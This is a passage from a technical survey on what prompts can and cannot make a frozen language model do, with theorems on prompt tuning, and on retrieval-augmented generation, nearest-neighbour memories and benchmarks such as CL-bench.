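*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prompt can fail on a single layer even when the dataset has only two inputs. The inputs, [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], have two tokens each and share the last one. For each input, the layer must produce a particular output vector at the last position.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the attention outputs at that position without a prompt. With a prompt, they become

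λᵢ · aᵢ + μᵢ · p

where λᵢ and μᵢ are positive numbers and p is the attention output from the prompt alone. Because p depends only on the prompt and x₀, it is the same vector for both examples. Let bᵢ be the attention output that would give the right answer for example i. Solving for p shows that it must be a positive combination of bᵢ and −aᵢ, once for each example. Each condition confines p to a flat wedge in a space with many dimensions. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues choose x₁ and x₂ so that the two wedges have no point in common, and then no p can satisfy both conditions. A longer prompt doesn't help, since its whole effect still comes down to one vector p.

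The proof assumes attention matrices of full rank and a condition on the layer's MLP, the small network that processes each position separately after the attention step. The condition holds, for example, if the MLP's weights are small enough and the vectors have at least four dimensions. In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt eventually stopped reducing the error. Fine-tuning the MLP or applying a small LoRA update brought the error almost to zero. For deeper networks, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have only a weaker result. It requires every attention block and MLP to shrink the differences between its inputs, which limits the size of the prompt vectors.

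### How many items a prompt can hold

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-layer result to several attention heads and to approximate answers, keeping only the condition on the MLP. It also proves a limit for transformers of any depth with a counting argument. Prompts that differ very little produce nearly the same outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results. If there are more possible lists of answers than distinguishable results, most lists are unreachable with prompts of that length.

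Let m_p be the length of the prompt, m the length of each answer, r the largest size of a token vector and ε the permitted error. L is the most by which the transformer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The number k of unrelated input–output pairs that a prompt can reliably hold is then at most about

k ≈ (m_p / m) · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

With L = 100 and r/ε = 30, the ratio of logarithms is about 4, so a prompt of 100 tokens could hold at most about 40 answers of ten tokens each. If L were a thousand times larger, the limit would be about 70 answers. These values are invented, but they show that prompt length matters much more than the model's sensitivity.

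The limit applies to arbitrary lists, in which no answer helps to predict another, but not to answers that follow a rule. If the weights support doubling, the short prompt "Double the number" can produce correct answers for infinitely many inputs. So the theorem limits how many separate facts a prompt can hold, but doesn't settle how many new inputs a stored instruction can cover.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that there is a maximum number of items however long the prompt gets, and present this as the first formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts. That explanation seems doubtful because the maximum is so high. It grows roughly as (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of a token vector. Even if Lr is only 1, a model with 768 dimensions, like BERT from 2018, would have a maximum above 10²³¹. No real context holds anywhere near that many items, so the trouble with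 long contexts must have other causes.

### Limits on prompts made of words

Most scaffolds can supply only text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find a good text prompt, how its length matters, and when it will work on new inputs.

Finding a good prompt can be very hard. Given a transformer, a set of questions with answers, and a limit on the error, deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length meets the limit is NP-complete. This means a proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task so that a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single question and answer. But it concerns the worst case, and practical search methods only need to work for the models people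 actually use.

If the answer grows much faster than the prompt, the prompt has almost no effect on the average error per token. For example, after 10,000 tokens of answer, a 20-token prompt is a tiny part of the context. There are also too few short prompts to pick out every possible long answer.

This limits short prompts less than it seems to, because Yu, Liu and colleagues calculate the error for each token with the correct earlier part of the answer already in the context. A prompt that makes the model begin a 10,000-token answer in French may greatly reduce the error on the first few tokens but make little difference after that, since the French text already in the context is enough to keep the model writing in French. The average error barely changes, even though the model would have written the whole answer in English without the prompt.

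A prompt much longer than the answer causes the opposite problem, which Yu, Liu and colleagues call the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". The question becomes such a small part of the context that the model gives an answer nearly the same probability whichever question it receives. The theorem covers questions of the same length that end in the same token, with answers longer than the question. It doesn't give the length at which the effect begins in any real model. It also doesn't cover one of the most common uses of a long context, which is asking a detailed question with a short answer about a large document.

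Neither problem is inevitable when the prompt grows in proportion to the answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues construct transformers that avoid each problem, but don't show that ordinary models do. Their theorems therefore don't fully support their advice to keep prompts proportional to answers.

There is also a proof that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with a small error if the prompt's length may grow only as a power of the answer's length. If the answers have a fixed maximum length, a suitably designed transformer can do it.

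Their last result concerns prompts that people or programs have chosen because they work on N examples. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on new examples differs from the rate on the N examples by at most

(√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))) / √N

where L is now the prompt's maximum length and T the size of the vocabulary. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 takes about 183,000 examples. People often get by with far fewer. The guarantee has to cover every transformer, including one built to treat the prompt as a list of answers to the N examples and to fail on all others. Yu, Liu and colleagues use just such a transformer to show that the number of examples needed really does grow in proportion to the prompt's length. Nothing in the formula reflects what the model learned in pretraining, which is probably why short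 instructions usually carry over so much better.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, do take pretraining into account. They treat the training data as a mixture of many tasks. During training, the network sees sequences from one task after another without being told which task it is. The best possible predictor in this situation follows Bayes' rule:

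P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | task, context) · P(task | context)

An ideal predictor works out what each possible task would produce next and weights each prediction by how probable the task is, given the context so far. A well-trained network should come close to this. A prompt works as evidence, making some tasks more probable and others less.

In this account, a long enough prompt can make the predictor nearly optimal for any single task that had a positive probability in pretraining. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks or a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture.

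The problem with mixtures is easy to calculate for coin flips. Suppose a predictor was trained on sequences of flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads, or bias, was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Suppose a prompt must make this predictor imitate a source that picks a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, then flips that coin repeatedly.

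Before the first flip, the right prediction is 0.5. If the first flip is a head, the coin with bias 0.8 becomes four times as probable as the other, and the right prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the coin is almost certainly the one with bias 0.8, and the right prediction is very close to 0.8.

For the predictor to start at the correct probability of 0.5, the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails. If it contains *a* of each, the predicted probability of heads is (*a* + 2)/(2*a* + 3) after one further head and (*a* + 11)/(2*a* + 12) after ten.

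| Prompt | Before any flip | After 1 head | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| No prompt (a = 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 2 heads, 2 tails | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 heads, 3 tails | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

A correct prediction after one head requires a = −0.11, and a correct prediction after ten heads requires a = 2.33, so no value of a fits both. Adding flips to the prompt concentrates the predictor's probability near a bias of 0.5, but the target splits it between 0.2 and 0.8. A distribution over biases that starts uniform can't develop more than one peak, and the target has two.

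Genewein and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on such coins. When the target was a single coin with bias 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, but the best of the 64 possible hard prompts of six flips did not. When the target was the mixture of two coins, neither soft nor hard prompts reached the optimum, even when the soft prompt had 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning did reach it, as did LoRA on the transformer. The soft prompts failed on the mixture even though the theory doesn't strictly cover them, since a vector that corresponds to neither heads nor tails isn't evidence about a coin.

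The failure depends on what the predictor learned in pretraining. If it had trained only on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 in equal numbers, it would need no prompt. Genewein and colleagues also consider an idealised predictor whose mixture includes every computable process. A prompt can bring this predictor arbitrarily close to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be extremely long. They think a mixture of programs may describe the largest language models better than a mixture of coins does.

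They also found that soft prompts brought a transformer with random, untrained weights close to the optimum for the two-coin mixture, at least for the 50 flips they had trained the prompts on. After that, its predictions quickly got worse. The Bayesian account can't explain how these prompts worked, because an untrained network has learned no tasks for a prompt to identify.

### Transformers that a prompt can program

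To get positive results, researchers usually design the weights themselves. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues do this in the same paper as their two-example dataset. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. For example, an input of two numbers, each rounded to 0 or 0.5, has four possible values. If the output also has four, there are 4⁴ = 256 tables from inputs to outputs. They then construct a transformer that contains every table and uses the prompt as the number of the table to apply. With a fine enough grid, every function that doesn't change too abruptly has a table that comes close to it. Such a transformer would be enormous, and the prompt only selects a function already stored in the weights.

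The prompt can also contain the table. Petrov and colleagues give a construction for a vocabulary of V tokens in which a single soft vector lists the response to each token, and the weights only look up the entry. This vector can specify any of the Vⱽ possible tables. A single ordinary token has only V possible values, so with a vocabulary of ten tokens it could select only ten of the ten billion possible tables.

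*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that much smaller transformers are enough. With suitable weights, a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function, and the paper calculates how long the prefix must be for a given precision. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that for functions from one sequence to another, the number of layers grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives an eight-layer construction that uses a special activation function in the first layer to reduce the number of prompt tokens.

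Universality proofs of this kind can require absurdly large prompts. Meyer and colleagues calculated that a 2025 construction by Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorize two short pairs with a model of BERT's width.

Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete. A single transformer of finite size can calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is in effect a program that the transformer runs. This transformer is also nearly as efficient as the whole class of transformers of unlimited size. Other proofs of universality give the model an external memory to read and write, so they belong with stored programs.

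A recent result doesn't need designed weights at all. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take a single attention layer with random weights and calculate a soft prompt that makes it approximate a chosen function. They use a statistical method from 1964, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a point x from n known examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

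f(x) ≈ Σ wᵢ · yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This is a weighted average of the known values in which nearby examples count most, and h determines how near they must be. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights. Expanding the square in the exponent gives a ‖x‖² term that is the same for every example and therefore cancels. The rest of the exponent is linear in x, like an attention score.

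Each example therefore gets one prompt vector, which has to satisfy d + 2 linear equations, where d is the number of entries in x. One equation makes the vector's value equal yᵢ, and the others make its attention score match the exponent. The random weights are the coefficients, so a solution exists for almost every random choice of weights as long as the model's vectors have at least d + 2 dimensions. Hsu and Lai also add a constant to the scores of all prompt vectors, so that hardly any attention goes to x itself.

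The drawback is that the prompt must be long. For functions without sudden jumps in slope or value, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary along one dimension, and 64 times as many if they vary along ten. The vectors also get larger, so they may be far outside the range of real token embeddings. All the system's information about the function is in the prompt, as labelled examples, and the random weights only provide a way to average them.

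### Context as a temporary change of weights

Other researchers describe in-context learning as if the context changed the weights. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer with suitable weights can use the examples in its context to carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network.

The simplest case is a linear model that predicts y as w · x and starts from w = 0. One step of size η on the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

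η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention without the softmax computes exactly this if the inputs xᵢ serve as keys, the answers yᵢ as values and x as the query. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η = 0.2, w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the layer predicts 6 for an input of 3. It has fitted a model to the examples without changing its own weights. Those weights must be set up for the calculation, and the example doesn't show that large language models do the same.

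Benoit Dherin and colleagues published a more general identity in 2025. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Then

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The MLP produces the same output with the context as it would without it if ΔW were added to the weights. For example, using single numbers, if W = 2 and the context raises a from 1 to 3, then Wa = 6. Without the context, a weight of 6 gives the same product, so ΔW = 4. If the block also has a connection that bypasses the MLP, a bias must change too.

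The identity holds for any weights and any context, useful or not, as long as a isn't zero, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything. ΔW also depends on a, so it is different for every token, whereas fine-tuning makes a single change for all later inputs. For a system with an external memory, the comparison still helps explain how a note put back into the context at every call can have some of the effects of a weight change without altering the stored weights.

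### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each theorem assumes about the weights. The usual positive result has the form "there are weights θ such that, for every function f, some prompt P works". The negative results on a single layer have the form "for given weights θ, there is a function f for which no prompt P works". Both can be true, just as some computers are programmable but not every pocket calculator is. Petrov and colleagues make the same point about their own two papers. The transformers in the 2024 paper can approximate any function without changing their attention patterns because their weights suit the purpose. A model that has only learned to sort in ascending order doesn't have such weights.

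This explanation isn't enough to reconcile Hsu and Lai's theorem, which holds for almost any one-layer transformer, with Wang, Chauhan and colleagues' proof that one-layer transformers can't fit certain pairs of examples. The two results use different inputs. Hsu and Lai use a single-token input, and the output appears at that token's position. Changing the token changes how much attention each prompt vector receives, so the prompt's contribution can vary freely with the input. In the two-example dataset, the output appears at x₀, which is the same in both examples. The prompt's contribution therefore has the same direction in both, and the information that distinguishes them comes from another token, which the prompt can't make the transformer treat differently.

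Yu, Liu and colleagues' theorem about answers of unlimited length also needs a separate explanation, because it applies to all weights. They note that Qiu and colleagues modeled their transformer on an earlier design by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, in which attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score. Yu, Liu and colleagues assume ordinary softmax attention, which always gives every token some share, and their proof relies on the question's share shrinking as the prompt grows. This assumption and their limits on the length of the prompt and on the error probably account for most of the difference between the two results.

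### What remains open for large pretrained models

A large language model's weights come from pretraining and are neither random nor designed for a proof. The positive theorems don't show that pretraining produces a model that a prompt can program, and Hsu and Lai name this as a common weakness of earlier work. Their result avoids this weakness for a single layer and single-token inputs, but it doesn't extend to a deep model that reads whole sentences.

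The negative theorems leave as much open. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues' two-example result covers one layer, and they list extending it to several layers as unfinished work. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly studied toy problems and that large models may pick up very complex behaviours in pretraining. Their small model failed at counting because its training never required counting. Training on much of the world's text includes counting, sorting in both directions and following written definitions of unfamiliar procedures. If a new task combines such skills, a prompt may be enough, according to Petrov and colleagues' results.

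It is also hard to say which tasks are really new to such a model. Genewein and colleagues can specify the distribution of coins exactly, but the mixture of tasks in the largest models' pretraining is known only implicitly. When a prompt makes a model succeed at an unfamiliar task, one can nearly always suppose that the model already had the necessary skills. The claim that prompts only elicit existing skills is therefore hard to test unless researchers say in advance which skills a model lacks.

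Most of the limits apply to a fixed calculation from input to output, but current models often write long intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so a prompt can start a computation that no single pass could complete. Qiu and colleagues proved that, with the right weights, a model working this way can in principle compute anything a computer program can. Experiments are needed to find out how much a prompt can achieve with an actual model's weights and the notes or documents that a real scaffold can find and store.

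## Retrieving text from an external store

The most common way to give a frozen model new information is to store documents outside it as ordinary text and copy the relevant parts into its context. The system may fail to find the right passage, the passage may not fit in the context, or the model may answer incorrectly even with the passage in front of it.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, because a whole book rarely fits in the context window and most of it would be irrelevant. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. More passages fit in the context window when they are short, but a split can separate a sentence from the one that explains it.

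An encoder then turns each passage into a single vector, also called an embedding. A second encoder turns each question into a vector of the same length. Lewis and colleagues took both encoders from an earlier project, which had trained them so that a question's vector has a large inner product with the vectors of passages containing the answer. (An inner product is found by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results.) Comparing the question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so an index links vectors that lie close together, and the search follows these links and skips most of the collection. This method, called approximate nearest-neighbour search, occasionally misses the best match.

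The encoder computes the passage vectors before the question arrives, so they can't depend on it. Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a small model that reads the question together with one candidate passage and scores the pair. It is too slow for millions of passages but fast enough for the best hundred. The software then adds the highest-scoring passages to the context window until it is full, and the language model writes its answer.

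Lewis and colleagues named the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For a question x and an answer y, their basic formula is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k best passages z. The retriever, with weights η, gives each passage a probability proportional to the exponential of its inner product with the question. The language model, with weights θ, gives the probability of the answer once it has that passage. This is the same kind of sum as the *Memento-Skills* formula in the furniture-shop example.

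A variant takes the sum separately for every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the retriever gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. With either passage, the answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the basic formula gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. In the variant, each token gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variant did better at writing quiz clues about Hemingway, for example, where one passage mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. Most later systems get a similar benefit by putting all the passages into one context.

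Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the original RAG system's language model, which had 400 million weights, along with its question encoder, and froze only the passage vectors. After training, they replaced the store without changing the weights. They asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With the Wikipedia of the matching year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other year's copy, it got 12% and 4% right, so for facts like these the answers clearly came from the store. On other questions the weights contributed too, since the system still got 11.8% of one set right when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

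### A frozen reader

Levine and colleagues tested whether the language model could stay frozen. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine questions with answers in Wikipedia. The leading systems fine-tuned a model of fewer than a billion weights to read roughly 100 passages at once, and doing the same with a much larger model took too much compute. The frozen J1-Large's context window held only about 17 of the 100 passages, so the choice of passages mattered.

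A re-ranker with 110 million weights learned from training examples that each contained one passage with the answer and 23 without it, all from the retriever's top 100. On the development set, it raised the share of questions whose answer appeared in the context from 77.2% to 80.4%, and the share that J1-Large answered correctly from 46.6% to 48.7%.

On the test set, the larger J1-Grande, with 17 billion frozen weights, scored 51.6. Fusion-in-Decoder, a fine-tuned system that read all 100 passages from the same retriever, scored 51.4. The difference is about seven questions, so the two performed about equally. But the frozen model was more than twenty times the size of the fine-tuned one, and J1-Large, with seven billion weights, scored only 49.9. Freezing therefore made it practical to use a much larger reader, but didn't make the reader better. J1-Grande also used a soft prompt trained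 on these questions, so it wasn't working from plain text alone.

The store's contribution is easier to see, since J1-Large with a soft prompt but no passages scored 21.6, less than half its score with them. On the development set, the answer was in the context for 80.4% of questions, but the model gave it for only 48.7%. Part of this gap arises because the scoring rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and because a passage can contain the right name by coincidence. The rest comes from the model's failure to use text that retrieval had found.

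### What one vector per passage can't find

Geometry also limits which combinations of passages a retriever can return if it uses a single vector per passage. Suppose every vector has two entries and the same length, so that all the passages lie on a circle. The two passages closest to any question are always neighbours on the circle. Ten passages form 45 possible pairs, but the retriever can return only the ten neighbouring pairs, whatever encoder produces the vectors.

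Vectors with more dimensions allow a search to return more combinations of documents, but the number is still limited. Orion Weller and colleagues proved this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) and estimated the practical limit. They adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, so that every pair of documents would be the top two results for some query, and added documents until this failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they put the limit at about four million documents for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096. Real encoders should fail with fewer documents, because they have to compute the vectors from text.

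The LIMIT test collection contains 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. A typical query is "Who likes apples?", and exactly two documents are correct. The best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct documents even when they could return 100 documents per query. BM25, a decades-old method that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, found nearly all of them.

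The geometric limit can't fully explain this failure. LIMIT has far fewer than 250 million documents, yet even models with vectors of 4,096 numbers failed on it, probably because their training had taught them to match overall topics and these documents all have the same topic. Whatever the cause, the practical solution is to search by words as well as by vectors, as Levine and colleagues had already done in 2022. They combined another embedding model with BM25. After re-ranking, J1-Large's context contained the answer for 83.2% of questions, and J1-Grande's test score rose to 53.7.

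### Mixing a memory into the model's predictions

A store can also influence a model without adding text to its context. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, whose memory holds one entry for each token in a collection of text. The system builds this memory by running the frozen model once over the collection. Each entry pairs a key, the vector the model computed from the preceding text, with a value, the token that came next. Three billion tokens therefore give three billion entries.

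To predict the next token of a new text x, the system computes the model's vector f(x) and finds the nearest keys, 1,024 of them in the original experiments. Each neighbour votes for its token, and near neighbours count more:

p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), over the neighbours i whose token is y

Here d is the squared distance. The final prediction mixes these votes with the model's own probabilities:

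p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The memory can raise the probability of a token that the model alone would almost never produce. Suppose the next token begins the title of an obscure novel. The model gives the right token a probability of 0.02, but the memory contains several similar sentences and gives it 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215, more than ten times the model's own figure. The notation y ~ p_θ(y | g(x, M)) doesn't cover this design, because the memory changes the probabilities after the model has computed them.

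Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training the same design on about three billion tokens reduced it to 15.17. Keeping the first model and using the three billion tokens as a memory reduced it to 13.73, so looking up the data worked better than training on it for predicting Wikipedia text.

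In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether this makes a model better at anything else. They gave three open models of seven or eight billion weights a memory of 610 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, news and reviews, or one of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the memory matched the text. The models made small, uneven gains on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and mostly none on tasks that required reasoning. Llama-2-7B solved 14.8% of school mathematics problems on its own, 12.1% with the general memory and 13.5% with the textbooks.

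The data support the conclusion that the memory doesn't help reasoning. Geng and colleagues go further and conclude that it hurts, but many of the losses are smaller than one point. In a more informative experiment, they removed retrieval errors by making sure that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3-8B still got about half the answers wrong, although its score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles.

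One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The retrieved neighbours were all actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Each entry in the store records what followed one stretch of text, and no stretch combined the two facts. The neighbours' votes are also added too late for the model to reason about them, much like the vectors that *Prometheus Mind* injects one layer before the end. Passages in the context avoid this problem because every layer can use them.

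### Wrong answers with the right text in the context

A long input can hurt a model's performance even when the right passage is in the context. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues separated the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the passage. They tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even when a model could recite all the relevant text correctly, its performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as they lengthened the input, while staying well within the advertised context window.

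The decline persisted when the extra material was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to it. *TokenMem* suggests that other tokens draw attention away from the passage, but this cannot explain the decline when those tokens are blocked, since they receive no attention. Dilution may still be part of the problem in ordinary use, but something else about long inputs must contribute, perhaps the greater distances between positions. Each passage added to the window raises the chance that the answer is there, but may lower the chance that the model uses it well.

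The other reason is that the passage may contradict what the model learned in training, as the false passages did in the *TokenMem* experiments. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024) studied this conflict in *ClashEval*, using more than 1,200 questions about topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. They altered the correct figure in each passage by varying amounts. Models that answered correctly without the passage adopted the wrong figure more than 60% of the time when given it. They did so less often when the altered figure was highly implausible, and more often when they had given their original answer a low probability.

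That is a sensible way to treat a source of unknown quality, but it means the model can't distinguish a surprising, correct update from an error. If a drug's recommended dose changes by a factor of ten, the old answer becomes dangerous, and the model is especially likely to ignore the passage that gives the new one.

### Unfamiliar knowledge in the context

In most of these tests, the answer is a single fact. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can work with a whole body of unfamiliar knowledge, such as the legal system of an invented country or the rules of a new programming language. Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented the material, altered real material or took it from obscure sources. Each context contains everything its tasks require,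 so the benchmark does not test retrieval.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Less than 1% were solvable without the context, so nearly all the successes depended on the new material. In one task, the context documents the software of a fictional drone company, and a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

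Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and one failure could have several. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55.3% of its failed answers, misapplied context in 61.5% and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. Stronger models tended to ignore less context than weaker ones but misapplied it nearly as much. Models did worst when they had to work out a law from data or act within a simulated environment, solving an average of 11.8% of these tasks. They did much better with written regulations, where GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks. Success rates also fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5's rate dropped by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, though longer inputs may also come with harder tasks.

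The answers were probably better than these scores make them look, because a task has 16.6 criteria on average and an answer must meet all of them. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 0.917, independently of the others, would solve only about 24% of such tasks. Real errors cluster in some tasks, so GPT-5.1's success rate per criterion was probably lower than 0.917, but a failed task may still have had a mostly correct answer. Whether a mostly correct answer is good enough depends on the use. For example, a delivery plan is useless if it leaves out the airspace request.

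Scores had barely moved by the summer. Hy3 scored 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% in a table that Tencent released with Hy3 in July, according to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026). BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life* lists GPT-5.5 as the best of twelve models, with 22.2%, on CL-bench Life, a companion benchmark built from messy everyday material such as group chats and personal archives.

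These models already have successors, and some related abilities have improved quickly. In November, Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86 on the very-long-context part of SuperCLUE, a Chinese test suite, as 快科技 reported in *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). That was 41 points higher than its preview version's score. But a high long-context score doesn't guarantee a high score on CL-bench. Dou and colleagues consider handling long texts necessary for their tasks but not sufficient.

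Better scaffolding hasn't closed the gap so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) compared twelve existing methods on CL-bench with giving the model the full context and found limited gains. It also traced 95.5% of the specifications for these tasks to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements.

The rise from under 1% to 23.7% is a real effect by the test of emptying M. It also requires more than retaining a fact, because the model has to apply an unfamiliar system to a case. Dou and colleagues explain that the knowledge is new and the model supplies the ability to reason with it. Their benchmark doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same contexts, so it doesn't show whether training would have worked better.

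### Adding facts by retrieval or by training

Other researchers have made that comparison for simpler facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles totaling 1.3 million tokens. Without the texts, the model got 39.5% right. Further training on the texts didn't help, probably because each fact appeared only once or in a few wordings. The team then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in the collection relate to one another. Training on this new text raised the score to 56.2%.

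Retrieval with the original weights reached 60.4%, and retrieval with the trained weights reached 62.6%. Training alone achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval, but it used 350 times as much text as the collection contained. The small further gain from combining the two suggests that the trained weights held some information that retrieval did not supply.

Models also use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the context than when they were learned through fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer who A's child is. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same invented statements either in its context or as training data. The model reversed the statements almost perfectly when they were in its context, but mostly failed after ordinary fine-tuning.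 *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found a similar gap with hypothetical news items and questions about their consequences.

The disadvantage of fine-tuning shrinks when the training data include inferences from the facts as well as the facts themselves. Lampinen and colleagues put statements in a model's context, had it derive reversals and other inferences, and added those inferences to the training data, which greatly improved fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' synthetic text probably works for the same reason. Fine-tuning can store new facts in the weights, but much of the reasoning has to be done beforehand, and in these experiments a language model did it with the facts in its context.

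Retrieval is therefore the better choice for a fact that changes often or matters to only one customer, as long as the search can find it. Training is more useful when an answer draws on more documents than any context could hold, or when the same material comes up so often that rereading it at every call takes more compute than training on it once. None of these studies shows whether retrieval or training works better for skills, which may not be written down anywhere.

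### Models trained to look facts up

A pretrained model already holds many facts in its weights, and these can conflict with the text in the store. Some researchers have therefore built retrieval into pretraining. REALM, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, learned to fill in missing words with the help of retrieved documents. DeepMind's Retro, from 2021, added layers to the network that attend to retrieved text.

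Pretraining with retrieval doesn't guarantee a better reader. Levine and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Retro of 7.5 billion weights with their frozen J1-Large, a model of about the same size pretrained without retrieval. On Natural Questions, Retro scored 45.5 with 20 passages, and J1-Large scored 48.8 with about 17 of those passages. The two models had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

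Another reason to use an external store is to control what the weights contain. Sewon Min and colleagues trained SILO only on text with permissive licences and kept riskier text in a store whose owner can remove documents at any time. Geng and colleagues had such proposals in mind when they warned that a nearest-neighbour memory can't make up for poor training data.

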